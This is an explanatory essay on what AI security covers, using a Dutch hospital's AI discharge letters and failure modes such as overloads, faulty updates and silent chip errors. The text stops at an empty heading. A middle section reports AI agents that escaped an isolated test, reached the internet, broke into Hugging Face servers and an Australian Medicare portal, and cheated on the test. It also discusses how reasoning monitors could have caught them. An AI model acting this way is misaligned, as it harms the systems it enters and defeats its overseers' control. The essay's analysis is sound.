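# AI Security Beyond Deliberate Attack: Accidental Failure, Fragile Infrastructure and Dependence on Supply

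## What does "security" mean, and what has to keep working for an AI system to work?

AI security is the practice of protecting AI systems, and the people and organisations that rely on them, from loss. Most work in AI security deals with attackers, such as thieves who copy a model or fraudsters who hide instructions in a document for a chatbot to follow. AI systems also stop working, or work badly, when nobody intends harm, for example because a software update goes wrong, a data centre loses power, or a company withdraws a model its customers depend on. Whether such losses count as security problems depends in part on what security is, a question political scientists were working on long before anyone asked it about AI.

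Wolfers wrote *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952) early in the Cold War, when American politicians could defend almost any foreign policy by appeal to national security. He thought the phrase let people put an attractive name on whatever they already favoured. He defined security in the objective sense as the absence of threats to acquired values, and in the subjective sense as the absence of fear that someone will attack those values. "Values" here covers anything that people prize, such as independence, rank or material possessions, and "acquired" limits the idea to what they already have. A hospital that worries about losing the AI model it uses now therefore has a security concern, while one that only hopes for a better model next year does not.

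Forty-five years later, Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, kept most of this but changed the wording to "a low probability of damage to acquired values". He found the phrase "absence of threats" ambiguous and wanted a definition that included events such as earthquakes. He compares a state that fears invasion with one that fears earthquakes. The first adopts a policy of deterrence, which makes an attack less likely if it works. The second adopts building codes, which don't make an earthquake less likely but do make people less likely to lose what they have. The codes clearly add to security under Baldwin's wording, but it is awkward to say so under Wolfers's because the threat is still there.

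*The concept of energy security* (Cherp and Jewell, 2014) starts from Baldwin's definition and treats vulnerability as a combination of exposure and resilience. Exposure is how likely a disruption is to hit a system and how severe it would be. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a disruption or to recover from it. Deterrence reduces exposure, while a building code mostly adds resilience. Computer specialists often use "vulnerability" more narrowly, for a flaw that an intruder can exploit. Energy researchers also distinguish shocks, which are sudden disruptions such as a power cut, from stresses, which are slow pressures such as a two-year chip shortage.

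### Baldwin's seven questions, asked of a hospital

A definition this general says little about any particular case, so Baldwin set out seven specifications in the form of questions:

1. Security for whom?
2. Security for which values?
3. How much security?
4. From what threats?
5. By what means?
6. At what cost?
7. In what time period?

In Baldwin's view, the first two are enough to define the concept. The other five guide people who want to pursue security, and nobody can compare two security policies without specifying the means, the cost and the period. Baldwin did not expect writers to answer all seven every time, though he warned that a definition broad enough to include every threat to everything a state values is nearly useless. *Security*, a later philosophical treatment by Welch, likewise holds that one can estimate security only for a particular object, against a particular source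 of harm, at a particular time. The Titanic, for example, was free of danger from icebergs on the morning of 14 April 1912 but in danger from them just before midnight.

The University Medical Centre in Groningen, in the Netherlands, has an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's next doctor what happened during the stay and what should follow. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool in April 2025. The company Epic supplies the hospital's electronic patient records, and its software passes the notes on a patient to GPT-4o, a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to write more of it). OpenAI developed GPT-4o, and the hospital reaches it through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Epic chose the model, and the hospital's researchers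 could not swap it for another. In routine use, doctors have to review and edit the drafts.

What security means depends on whom it protects, because the patient, the hospital and Epic would each lose something different if the tool failed. For the patient, it means that a correct summary reaches the next doctor in time and that the record stays private. Mehri and colleagues cite earlier research that associates late or inadequate summaries with medication errors and preventable readmissions.

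If we choose the hospital, one value to protect might be its doctors' working time, but there is little evidence that an AI outage would take up much of it. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot trial that 17 physicians completed at Kyoto University Hospital, found that physicians wrote summaries about 59 seconds faster with an AI draft. The confidence interval ran from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower, so the true saving could be zero.

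How much security the patient needs depends on how late a letter can be before someone is harmed. The limit is probably longer than a few minutes. Mehri and colleagues found finalised letters by physicians for only 300 of the 1,065 patients who left the hospital in their study week, which suggests that the hospital already tolerates some delay. A power cut, a faulty update or a lapsed contract could deprive the patient of the letter, although the hospital's security staff will think first of thieves who want patient records.

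The means are harder to choose. Doctors can go back to writing the letters themselves, which costs little and works as long as they keep up the skill. Or the hospital can run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters it can download and use without the developer. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* compared three such models on records from a Swiss hospital, and the smallest did best after extra training for the task. A hospital that ran its own model could produce letters without Microsoft's cloud, but it would need its own machines, its own electricity supply and someone to look after both.

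The hospital cannot spend the money for those machines on nurses. Baldwin insisted that costs always matter and that an extra unit of security is worth less to those who already have plenty. The answer can also depend on the time period. Going back to typing is enough for an afternoon without the tool, but it may not be enough over ten years if junior doctors never learn to write the letters unaided. Mehri and colleagues name the effect on junior doctors' education as a subject for further research.

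### What computer security protects

Computer security has a shorter and more fixed list of values, which US federal law defines. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who can see information, integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access to it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same wording across its security standards.

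In the hospital, confidentiality would fail if one patient's notes appeared in another patient's letter. Integrity would fail if an allergy dropped out of the record, and availability would fail if a doctor asked for a draft and got an error message. An intruder or an honest mistake could cause any of these failures. None of the three definitions mentions an attacker, but the clause that introduces them refers to protection from "unauthorized" access, disruption and destruction, and it is unclear whether a flood counts as unauthorised. Specialists disagree about whether a loss is a security matter if no attacker caused it.

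### What a discharge letter depends on

Availability is a broad requirement for an AI service because so much has to work at once. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes AI as the product of a series of inputs. A working model needs computing power, computing power needs chips, chips and data centres need electricity, and electricity depends on fuels and refined minerals. Picturing these inputs as a stack of layers is a simplification. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used more than 13,000 public documents to trace the links among about 9,700 organisations. They prefer the term "network" because the same company can be a supplier in one relationship and a customer in another.

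Much of this is hidden from the user. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), organisations often acquire AI inside a vendor's product and never list it separately in their register of dependencies. A hospital that lists Epic as a critical supplier could easily leave out OpenAI and Microsoft. Seven layers are enough to describe what such a list would miss, and each can fail without an attack.

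**The model** is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted until the program writes useful text. When it fails, it usually produces a bad draft. Clinicians in Groningen compared 292 AI summaries with physicians' letters for the same patients, without knowing which was which. They rated the AI versions as equally correct overall but less complete, and rejected nine of them as untrustworthy. A draft that omits a change of medication does no harm if the doctor who edits it notices the omission.

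**The serving software** takes in requests, screens them for forbidden content, limits how much each customer can send and returns the answers. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a drafting system that the team built for a group of five London hospitals on a rented GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The default content filter blocked some requests because it classed their language as violent, and the team had to install its own filter. The service also capped their use at 80,000 tokens (fragments of words) a minute. The model could accept 128,000 tokens at once, so one very long patient record could exceed a minute's allowance.

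**Login and network services.** The service has to recognise the customer, and the request has to reach the model. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, went down, and International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* lists login among the 15 components affected. OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error. The Groningen hospital would probably not have been affected, because Azure reported no downtime that day, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. A similar error in Microsoft's network, or in the hospital's own, would have cut off the drafts.

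**The cloud and its data centres.** An AI provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it, needs buildings full of computers and enough power and cooling to run them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) describes how more computing at a site requires more power and cooling, and how more cooling can require more water, which may bring the site up against the limits of its water permit. On the same September morning, an outage at a SpaceX data centre in Memphis interrupted the chatbot Grok. ITPro reported that SpaceX also apologised to its "compute partners". If cooling failed at the site that serves Groningen, the doctor would see no draft.

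**Chips and memory.** AI models run on specialised processors with very fast memory beside them, and Akimitsu counts only three firms that make this memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Faults at this level can go unnoticed. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) gives the example of a silent memory error that corrupts a model's parameters and causes systematic mistakes. The hospital would still receive its drafts on time, so availability would look perfect, but some drafts would be wrong, which is a loss of integrity.

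**Electricity and materials.** The power supply can suffer a shock, when a grid fault makes the voltage unstable and equipment shuts down, or a stress, when there isn't enough power. In the United States, according to Akimitsu, a new power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and that limits who can open new data centres. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. If gallium supplies stopped, existing chips would keep working. The hospital would be affected later and indirectly, because its provider would not have enough capacity for all its customers.

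**Permission.** The hospital may use the model only while the law and a series of contracts allow it, so the service can stop even when every machine is working. A common cause is the model's retirement. Microsoft's schedule gave 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for one version of GPT-4o and suggested GPT-5.1 as the replacement. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers who still call a retired model get only error messages. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model in an emergency, with less notice, if it is found to have security or compliance problems. A hospital with its own contract can use the notice period to test a replacement. Groningen's doctors have to rely on Epic to do that for them and, if Epic is late, on still being able to write the letter themselves.

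## Should AI security be defined by the presence of an attacker?

If criminals shut down the software that drafts Groningen's discharge letters, everyone would call it a security problem. If Epic were late in replacing a retired model, the doctors would also lose their drafts, but many specialists would not call that a security problem. They use an intent-based definition, in which security concerns deliberate attacks and safety concerns unintended harm. Others use an all-hazards definition, in which security covers loss from any source, whether attack, accident, structural fault or natural event.

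### The case for requiring an attacker

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the fullest account of the intent-based view. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It defines AI security as the system's ability to maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability under intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem therefore requires a valued asset, a weakness and an adversary who intends to exploit that weakness. A loss without an adversary is a safety problem, even though it may be just as severe.

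A system can do well on safety and badly on security, or the reverse. A self-driving car may be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical AI may protect its data perfectly while its biases harm patients. Lin and colleagues wrote partly because people had come to use the terms loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, for example, includes malicious use of AI under safety. Lin and colleagues accept that a broad meaning can be useful in public debate, but think it misleads people who have to choose tools.

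Their main illustration is a message that may change in transit. Suppose a hospital's computer sends a pharmacy a dose of 500 milligrams, and noise on the line sometimes alters a digit. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message by a public rule. A toy rule is to add up the digits, which gives 5. If noise turns 500 into 900, the pharmacy's computer gets 9 instead of 5 and rejects the message. But a forger who wants the patient to receive 900 milligrams can change the checksum to 9 as well, and the computer will accept the message. Real checksums use a better rule than addition, but the rule is still public, so the forger can still apply it.

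To stop the forger, the sender needs a message authentication code. The sender's computer calculates this code from the message and a secret key. Only the sender and the receiver hold the key, so the forger can't work out the right code for the altered dose.

The keyed code also catches noise, but someone has to look after the key, which is one reason people still use checksums. If the pharmacy loses its copy of the key, genuine prescriptions will fail the check even though nobody has attacked anything.

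A similar contrast appears in how engineers estimate risk. Suppose an AI service has two safeguards against harmful answers, and each misses 1 percent of the cases it should catch. If the misses are independent, the probability that both safeguards miss the same case is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. If the service receives 10,000 such cases a year, about one will get through on average.

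That figure applies only to cases that arrive by chance. An attacker who submits 10,000 different requests, each with a 0.01 percent chance of beating both safeguards, has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. An attacker who can see which safeguard stopped each attempt may need far fewer requests. Finding a trick that beats one safeguard takes about 100 tries on average, and finding one that beats the other takes about 100 more, so about 200 could be enough if both tricks work in the same request.

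*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as a difference between two mathematical problems. Let L(d, x) be the loss when a design d meets a situation x. People who work on accidents usually look for the design with the smallest average L over the situations the system is likely to meet, while people who work on attacks look for the design with the smallest maximum L, because an adversary will choose the worst x available. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it.

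Tests for attacks and accidents differ for the same reason. A single successful attack can discredit a defence, but a filter that attackers easily get round may still prevent plenty of accidental harm. Someone who judged the filter only by its record against attackers might discard a cheap and useful safeguard.

All this is a good reason to keep two methods, but it would be a weaker reason to restrict the word "security", since a hospital's security team could learn both methods and apply each where it fits.

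### Definitions that include floods

NIST takes the wider view in Special Publication 800-160, its guide to engineering secure systems, revised in 2022. It defines security as freedom from the conditions that can cause a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences. These conditions include worn-out parts as well as attacks. The definition is close to Baldwin's low probability of damage to acquired values, but NIST's version also requires someone to decide which consequences are unacceptable.

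An older NIST guide to risk assessment, Special Publication 800-30 (2012), sorts threat sources into four types:

- **Adversarial** sources are people, groups, organisations or states that set out to exploit a system, such as a gang that steals patient records.
- **Accidental** sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work, such as an administrator who deletes the wrong account.
- **Structural** sources are failures of equipment, software or environmental controls, such as a cooling unit that wears out.
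- **Environmental** sources are natural disasters, and failures of infrastructure that the organisation depends on but does not control, such as a flood or a regional power cut.

The guide has assessors rate an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. For the other three types, they rate the range of effects and can estimate likelihood from past records. NIST thus keeps the difference in method that matters to Lin and colleagues, but uses it as a step in the assessment rather than to decide what counts as security.

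European law uses both approaches. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Article 21 requires an "all-hazards approach" that protects computer systems and their physical surroundings, and the preamble mentions theft, fire, flood and power failure. Organisations have to plan for backups and disaster recovery as well as for intruders. After a significant incident, they must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, even if they don't yet know whether it was an attack. The warning should indicate, where applicable, whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act.

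The EU's AI Act treats accidental failure and deliberate attack separately. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring and in medical devices. Its fourth paragraph requires as much resilience as possible against errors, faults and inconsistencies, and lists backups and fail-safe plans as options. The fifth requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, for example by planting false material in its training data.

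As adopted in 2024, the AI Act was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 for most of them and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital covered by both laws may find flooding classed as a cybersecurity issue under NIS2 but as a robustness issue under the AI Act.

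Some protective measures work the same way whatever causes the problem. Lin and colleagues compare AI systems to buildings, with structural soundness standing for safety and locks for security. They put a building's ability to endure storms under safety, but they put backup generators under security, where the generators stand for keeping a system running during an attack. A hospital's generator starts when the mains supply fails, whether a saboteur or a storm brought down the cable. The intent-based definition would make the generator a security measure in the first case and a safety measure in the second, which is an awkward way to decide who should pay for it and test it.

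### Asking for both by name

Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages AI risk to include both safety and security objectives explicitly, and they fear that one will otherwise be left out. They don't try to settle what the two words should mean, but in their account, safety usually aims to prevent harm that a system does to the world around it, while security usually aims to protect the system itself from malicious outsiders. This distinction depends on the direction of the harm as well as the intent behind it.

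They illustrate the difference between safety and security with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer questions it should refuse. Critics reply that the danger is small because the bomb-making instructions people extract this way are naive and impractical. That reply addresses safety, but for a security specialist the refusal mechanism should work, and its failure matters even while the answers are harmless, because later models may give more practical ones.

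The best evidence for their worry comes from medical devices. US manufacturers already worked under a framework for managing safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity. Congress then passed a law in 2022 requiring them to do so. Funding can also separate safety from security. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excludes research on securing those systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded such research separately.

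Qi and colleagues also searched one of Meta's technical reports on its language models and found 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security". A word count is crude evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but the researchers note that all five uses were general and none addressed AI security problems. NIST's 2023 framework for AI risk lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, although NIST's general engineering guide defines security broadly enough to include accidents.

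Qi and colleagues admit that the line between hostile and ordinary use is not always clear. Some people deliberately feed a chatbot provocative material out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Microsoft's Tay in 2016, without necessarily wanting to harm anyone. One could in principle have asked Tay's users what they intended, but the intruders that several organisations discovered in 2026 were not people.

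### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, reported that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An AI agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions on its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

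OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well the company's models could exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards and ran them on computers that it meant to keep isolated from the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some looked for answers to the test on other companies' systems. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

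Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating but misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test.

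OpenAI's description of these events changed as it learned more. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal software service and caused an outage. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team removed exposed credentials and closed a known route to higher privileges. The company rebuilt the service and resumed the tests, but by 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. Another team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand its significance.

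OpenAI (2026) filed its 21 July public disclosure under "Security". It then brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to check its account of the intrusion, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, to assess the models' behaviour. By 26 August, OpenAI was calling that behaviour "misaligned", meaning at odds with the goals of the assigned tasks, and referring to dangerous actions "that no human directed".

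Each description was accurate but incomplete. The repairs of early July fixed the weaknesses in the software but left the models just as likely to look for new ones. This fits Qi and colleagues' argument well, because a team that sees only a security problem may fix the weaknesses and then restart the models that were exploiting them.

The Australian case happened earlier but came to light later. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, running without a public model's usual safeguards, was researching spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the government tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took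 ‘way too long’* describes the non-public material as aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records.

OpenAI's staff had found the break-in by August, while reviewing past runs for misaligned behaviour. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". They used an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email.

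OpenAI identified the event as misbehaviour by its own model and reported it as a weakness in someone else's website. Both descriptions were accurate, and the email said that an OpenAI model had found the weakness. It is hard to know whether a different heading would have sped things up, because the choice of mailbox probably mattered more.

The government used stronger language than OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the prime minister's office as saying that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" government websites. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its models "took actions we did not intend". Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their agents accessed outside systems, according to The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent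 breached government website in June*.

### Does an AI agent count as an attacker?

Lin and colleagues' examples of adversaries are all human: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored groups and malicious insiders. If only humans count, what happened at Hugging Face was a safety failure, because no person meant it to happen. OpenAI might accept that description of its own part, but it is a strange way to describe what happened to Hugging Face, where an intruder had taken private material from the company's servers. Hugging Face's security team would have had to wait for OpenAI's announcement to learn that this was not a security problem.

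A supporter of the intent-based definition could reply that the agents were attackers in every sense that matters to the victim. They pursued access step by step, and some of their recorded reasoning described the intrusion as outside the task. OpenAI quotes one agent as calling the activity "arguably unauthorized" before the work continued. Other agents declined to take part. A security team can't wait for philosophers to settle whether such text amounts to intent in the human sense. If purposeful behaviour is enough, the definition covers Hugging Face's loss, but intent no longer separates attacks from unintended failures, because the same act is an unintended failure for OpenAI and an intentional attack for Hugging Face.

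The all-hazards definition covers the loss, but classifying its source is harder because none of NIST's four threat sources fits an agent well. An agent is neither a person nor a state, so it doesn't match the 2012 guide's description of an adversarial source, and it isn't a person making a mistake either. The nearest match is structural, which includes software failures. But an assessor who classifies agents this way will rate the range of effects and may never ask how capable the agent is or what it is trying to achieve. Article 15 of the AI Act has a similar gap, since an agent run by a company is hardly an unauthorised third party in that company's own systems.

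The calculation with the two safeguards suggests that a better test is whether a system faces a persistent search for its weaknesses. The attacker was dangerous there because the attacker kept searching for the case in which both safeguards fail. Malice explains why a person would search, but it doesn't affect the calculation. OpenAI's agents also searched for days and shared their findings, so once one agent discovered a way through, others could use it. Worst-case analysis therefore seems right for any system that faces such a search. Lin and colleagues are right that defenders need different tools against an adaptive opponent, but that opponent doesn't have to be hostile or human.

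### Woodward and Rogoyski on the word "rogue"

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that talk of rogue agents moves responsibility away from people. Someone at OpenAI decided to reduce the safeguards, and someone built an environment that was not isolated enough. In their account, the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and the operators had set no boundaries that could be reliably enforced. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term risk lies in containment and deployment. Regulators who concentrate on the terms of public release will miss this risk, because it can arise inside a company, as it did in July.

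OpenAI's August report supports much of this. The company had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls used in the public version of ChatGPT reduced a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100.

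The report is harder to reconcile with the claim that the models merely did as they were told. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a system that pursues its objective without any representation of what its operator intended. Some of the agents' reasoning did represent that intent, at least in words, and a few agents stopped because of it. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which may have made the models more inclined to cheat in those ways later. Better containment would not have removed that inclination. But people at OpenAI designed the training as well, so the objection to the word "rogue" still holds even if the models' behaviour was part of the problem.

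The choice of words could also affect who is liable. Qi and colleagues suggest that, under US law and with many caveats, a company that builds no guardrails may be liable when its model causes harm, but a user who defeats reasonable guardrails may break the causal link to the company. At Hugging Face, no outside user had defeated the safeguards, and OpenAI had reduced them itself. Describing the agents as independent attackers would give OpenAI something like an outside culprit to blame when there was none.

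Australia is considering a rule that would make such a culprit less useful. Bot Mutiny reports that the government has accepted a recommendation to develop options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Laws of this type usually punish an organisation for not stopping a wrong, whether or not its managers intended it.

### Where each definition works

The two definitions agree about thieves and saboteurs. They come apart on other losses:

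| Loss | Intent-based definition | All-hazards definition |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model | Security | Security |
| A saboteur cuts a data centre's power | Security | Security |
| A storm cuts the same power | Safety, if anything | Security |
| An agent breaks into another company unbidden | Depends on whether an agent can be an adversary | Security, but the type of threat source is unclear |
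| A chatbot gives wrong medical advice because of a flaw in its training | Safety | Security, if a patient's health counts as an asset |

The intent-based definition is most useful before anything has gone wrong, when engineers are choosing defences, because it leads them to assume an opponent who will read the public rule and recalculate the checksum. It also helps police and prosecutors, who have to find out what somebody meant to do. It works badly in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows the cause. Hugging Face needed to shut the intruder out and find what was missing, whether the model belonged to a criminal or to a well-known company running a test.

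The all-hazards definition lets people respond to an incident before they know its cause. It also suits generators, backups and recovery plans, which protect against many causes at once. But it can be too broad, as the row about medical advice suggests. If a patient's health is an asset, almost any harmful mistake by an AI system becomes a security matter, and the word "security" no longer helps anyone decide what to do first. Another danger is that an organisation will estimate every threat from its past frequency. It would then put the chance of both its safeguards failing at 0.01 percent, which would be badly wrong once something started looking for a way past them.

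Lawmakers may not have to settle this question to decide what companies must report. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Australia plans to make AI companies report "misaligned behaviour or cyber incidents". OpenAI and Anthropic told the country's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to tell anyone. A rule covering both categories would have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in whether it considered it misaligned behaviour or a cyber incident.

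## How does a single AI service fail when nobody attacks it?

An AI service can fail by stopping or by giving wrong answers. Users notice a stoppage within minutes because they get an error message, but wrong answers can go unnoticed for weeks.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents in Microsoft's AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the severe ones, 49.8 percent involved slow or failing services and 35.7 percent involved a failure to set up a model or the resources it needed. In the other 14.5 percent, the service ran normally but its output was bad. The researchers traced 27.2 percent of severe incidents to infrastructure, 24.5 percent to wrong settings, 21.5 percent to bugs in code, 14.1 percent to customers' incorrect use and 12.7 percent to operators' mistakes. The figures are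 nearly three years old and come from one company. They probably understate bad output, because errors that nobody notices aren't reported.

### Overload

People and programs try again when a request fails, so a small shortage of capacity can grow quickly. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second, which is the most it can answer, and a fault cuts its capacity to 900. In the first second, 100 requests fail. If every failed request is sent again a second later, the service then receives 1,100 requests and 200 fail. After a minute, 6,000 failed requests are returning every second on top of the 1,000 new ones. Repairing the fault does not clear the backlog of retries, because the restored capacity is only enough for the new requests.

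Engineers can respond to an overload by adding capacity, turning some requests away early (load shedding) or switching off automatic retries. OpenAI did all three on 10 February 2026. An earlier reallocation had left one group of servers for its GPT-5.2 model with less capacity than expected, and that morning the group received more traffic than it could handle. Moving servers between groups of customers then caused a few more errors because some settings were incompatible.

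Some conversations take much more computing than others, so the load on an AI service depends on more than the number of requests. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 30 July ChatGPT ran short of capacity for the processing that some conversations needed. Some free and paying users could not start or continue conversations for almost an hour and a half.

### Faulty updates

A change in settings can stop a service even when it has plenty of servers. On 14 July, a change in traffic routing sent too many ChatGPT users to too few machines, and the website failed for some of them for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July, an incompatible settings update disrupted login and other functions twice within three hours (OpenAI, 2026).

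A bad update can also set off the retry problem. On 3 February a change introduced a type of data that OpenAI's software was not written to handle, and people could not log in or use ChatGPT normally. Most regions recovered in 51 minutes, but full recovery took almost three hours. OpenAI (2026) attributes part of the delay to retries that overloaded systems in one region.

Restoring the previous version is often the quickest remedy. Chen and colleagues found that engineers did this in 15.2 percent of severe incidents and fixed the code in only 7.6 percent. Bugs had caused nearly three times as many incidents as were resolved by fixing the code, but writing and testing new code takes too long when customers are waiting.

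### Hardware faults

The best public figures on hardware failure come from training, before anyone uses the model. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 GPUs, the specialised processors that run most AI. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Meta had planned 47 of them. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems accounted for about 78 percent of those.

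One broken GPU can stop thousands of others because each does part of a shared calculation and has to wait for the rest. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving the model's state, so training can restart from the last saved copy. Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and its staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

Meta has since published figures from a cluster about twice as large. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The Llama 3 rate works out at about 3.8 if each server held eight GPUs, so servers seem to have become more reliable. But clusters have grown faster than reliability has improved. The researchers estimate that something fails every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Restarting everything takes up to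 10 minutes, which leaves 8 for useful work, or 44 percent of the time. They divided the GPUs into groups that each train a copy of the model and regularly combine the results. When a GPU fails, only its own group has to restart, and useful time rises to 80 percent.

An interruption in training delays the developer but does not cut off anyone's chatbot. Hardware faults affect users when they hit the machines that answer requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that the company splits each of its Claude models across tens of chips or more, so one broken chip can disable a whole copy of a model. Other copies can take over its work if they have spare capacity, but otherwise the fault leads to an overload.

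### Chips that calculate wrongly without an alarm

A faulty chip may also keep running but produce wrong results, which engineers call silent data corruption. It often comes from a flaw in the silicon that appears only at certain temperatures or voltages, or with certain data, and sometimes only after months of use. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random errors that cosmic rays can cause.

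A chip stores a number as a row of bits, which are ones and zeros, and the damage an error does depends on which bit it changes. In an ordinary whole number, changing the rightmost bit alters the value by 1, while changing the 31st bit from the right alters it by more than a billion.

*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed single bits while a medical language model answered multiple-choice exam questions that it normally got right. Changes to the lowest 24 bits had no effect. Changes to the highest eight made only 5.8 percent of the answers wrong, but they altered the accompanying text in 84.9 percent of trials. A discharge letter is all text, so the larger figure is more relevant to Groningen, although it includes harmless changes in wording.

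Small errors can add up during training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared identical training runs on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that a cloud company had kept out of service because they made silent errors. In any single step, the errors distorted the adjustment to the parameters by about 5 percent at most, and by much less on most of the machines. Over many steps, the parameters still drifted away from those on the healthy machine. When models were given extra training for particular tasks, most performed about as well as they should have, but on some machines the training became unstable and in some cases ruined the model.

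Finding the faulty chip is slow. All 15 of Ma and colleagues' machines had failed the cloud company's checks, but three of them made no errors in one of the experiments. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven machines, after investigations lasting several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly jumped to enormous values.

One of Meta's testing tools takes 45 to 60 days to test all its machines, and another covers them in days by running short tests alongside normal work. Developers can also watch for sudden jumps in a model's training error, as the Chinese company ByteDance does. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites ByteDance's count of 38,236 failures with an explicit warning and 5,948 without one over three months on 9,600 GPUs. By the time the training error jumps, the fault is already affecting the model. A service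 that writes letters lacks even that signal, because nobody has the correct letter to compare with each draft.

### When the data change

A model can get worse when its input changes, even if its parameters, chips and software stay the same. Groningen's doctors might adopt a new template for their notes, or prescribe a drug released after GPT-4o's training. The drafts could then become less accurate, and there would be no update to undo. Someone would have to keep checking a sample of drafts against the patients' records. Chen and colleagues have no separate category for this cause, so we can't tell from their figures how common it is.

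### Anthropic's three bugs

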